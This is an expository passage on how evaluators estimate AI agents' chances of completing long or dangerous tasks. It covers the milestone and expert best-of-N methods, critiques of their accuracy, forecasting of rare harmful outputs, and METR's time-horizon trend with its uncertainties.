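When an agent fails every attempt at a long task, evaluators can measure its success on the parts. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The milestone method divides the task into a sequence of n subtasks, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed those before, and multiplies the success rates:

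$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its estimated chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen runs per milestone are enough for a rough figure.

The other method, expert best-of-N, uses likelihood more directly. At each step the agent proposes N continuations, the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the continuation ranked i, the evaluators multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

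*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so that the true success rates could be measured. The team ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo on ten multi-step tasks, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. When a run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone method gave good estimates, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on just one task. When only the final answer had to be right, as in most real uses, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones, even though the team had deliberately chosen sequential tasks.

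Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the true rates. Much of this follows from the formula, because the multiplier is at most one half even when the model's top choice is right. An agent that made ten perfect choices in a row would get an estimated success rate of about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as importance sampling with the wrong weights. The correct weight would be the probability of the chosen continuation under the agent divided by its probability under the expert's selection.

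These errors matter most when evaluators use the estimates to reassure people. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits a task in which Phuong's team asked Gemini 1.0 agents to implement a research paper. The agents failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones, and the team reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the probability of complete success. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above about 7%. The reported bound looks tighter because it multiplies the milestone estimates together, which assumes that the agent has to pass through every milestone.

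### Rare outputs from small samples

For some outputs, evaluators want to know the likelihood of a particular text. Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), forecast how often a deployed model will produce harmful outputs that never appeared in testing. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a harmful output. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of test queries, and extend that trend to up to a thousand times more queries.

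They also forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing a given keyword exceeds some threshold, when no query in the test set exceeds it. Their method, which fits only the tail of the distribution, predicted these shares well. Fitting a log-normal curve to the probabilities severely underestimated them, because a moderate error in the tail greatly changes how many queries cross the threshold.

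The model stays the same throughout, so this forecasts behaviour that appears when the model is used more heavily. It would not predict the abilities of the next model, or of the same model after more training.

### Forecasting from the length of tasks

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, forecasts agents' progress from graded task difficulty instead. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each task and fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer:

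$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The measure counts only the outcome, regardless of how many routes lead to it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

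Success on shorter tasks replaces likelihood as the early measurement. A task 16 times longer than today's horizon will reach a 50% success rate after four doublings of the horizon, or about 14 months at the current pace. That is more warning than the roughly ten months that Snell's finetuning method gave at best, but the forecast is for a typical task of that length, and two tasks that take people equally long can become solvable at very different times.

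The trend can also change speed. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. By March a new model had reached about 12, and Cotra, who works at METR, judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

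It is hard to measure precisely how long tasks take humans, and some tasks have only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date of any milestone by about four months.

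A bigger uncertainty is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated task length was 33 times longer than in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's. Even if AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on the benchmark, a gap of that size would leave it about a year and a half behind, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.
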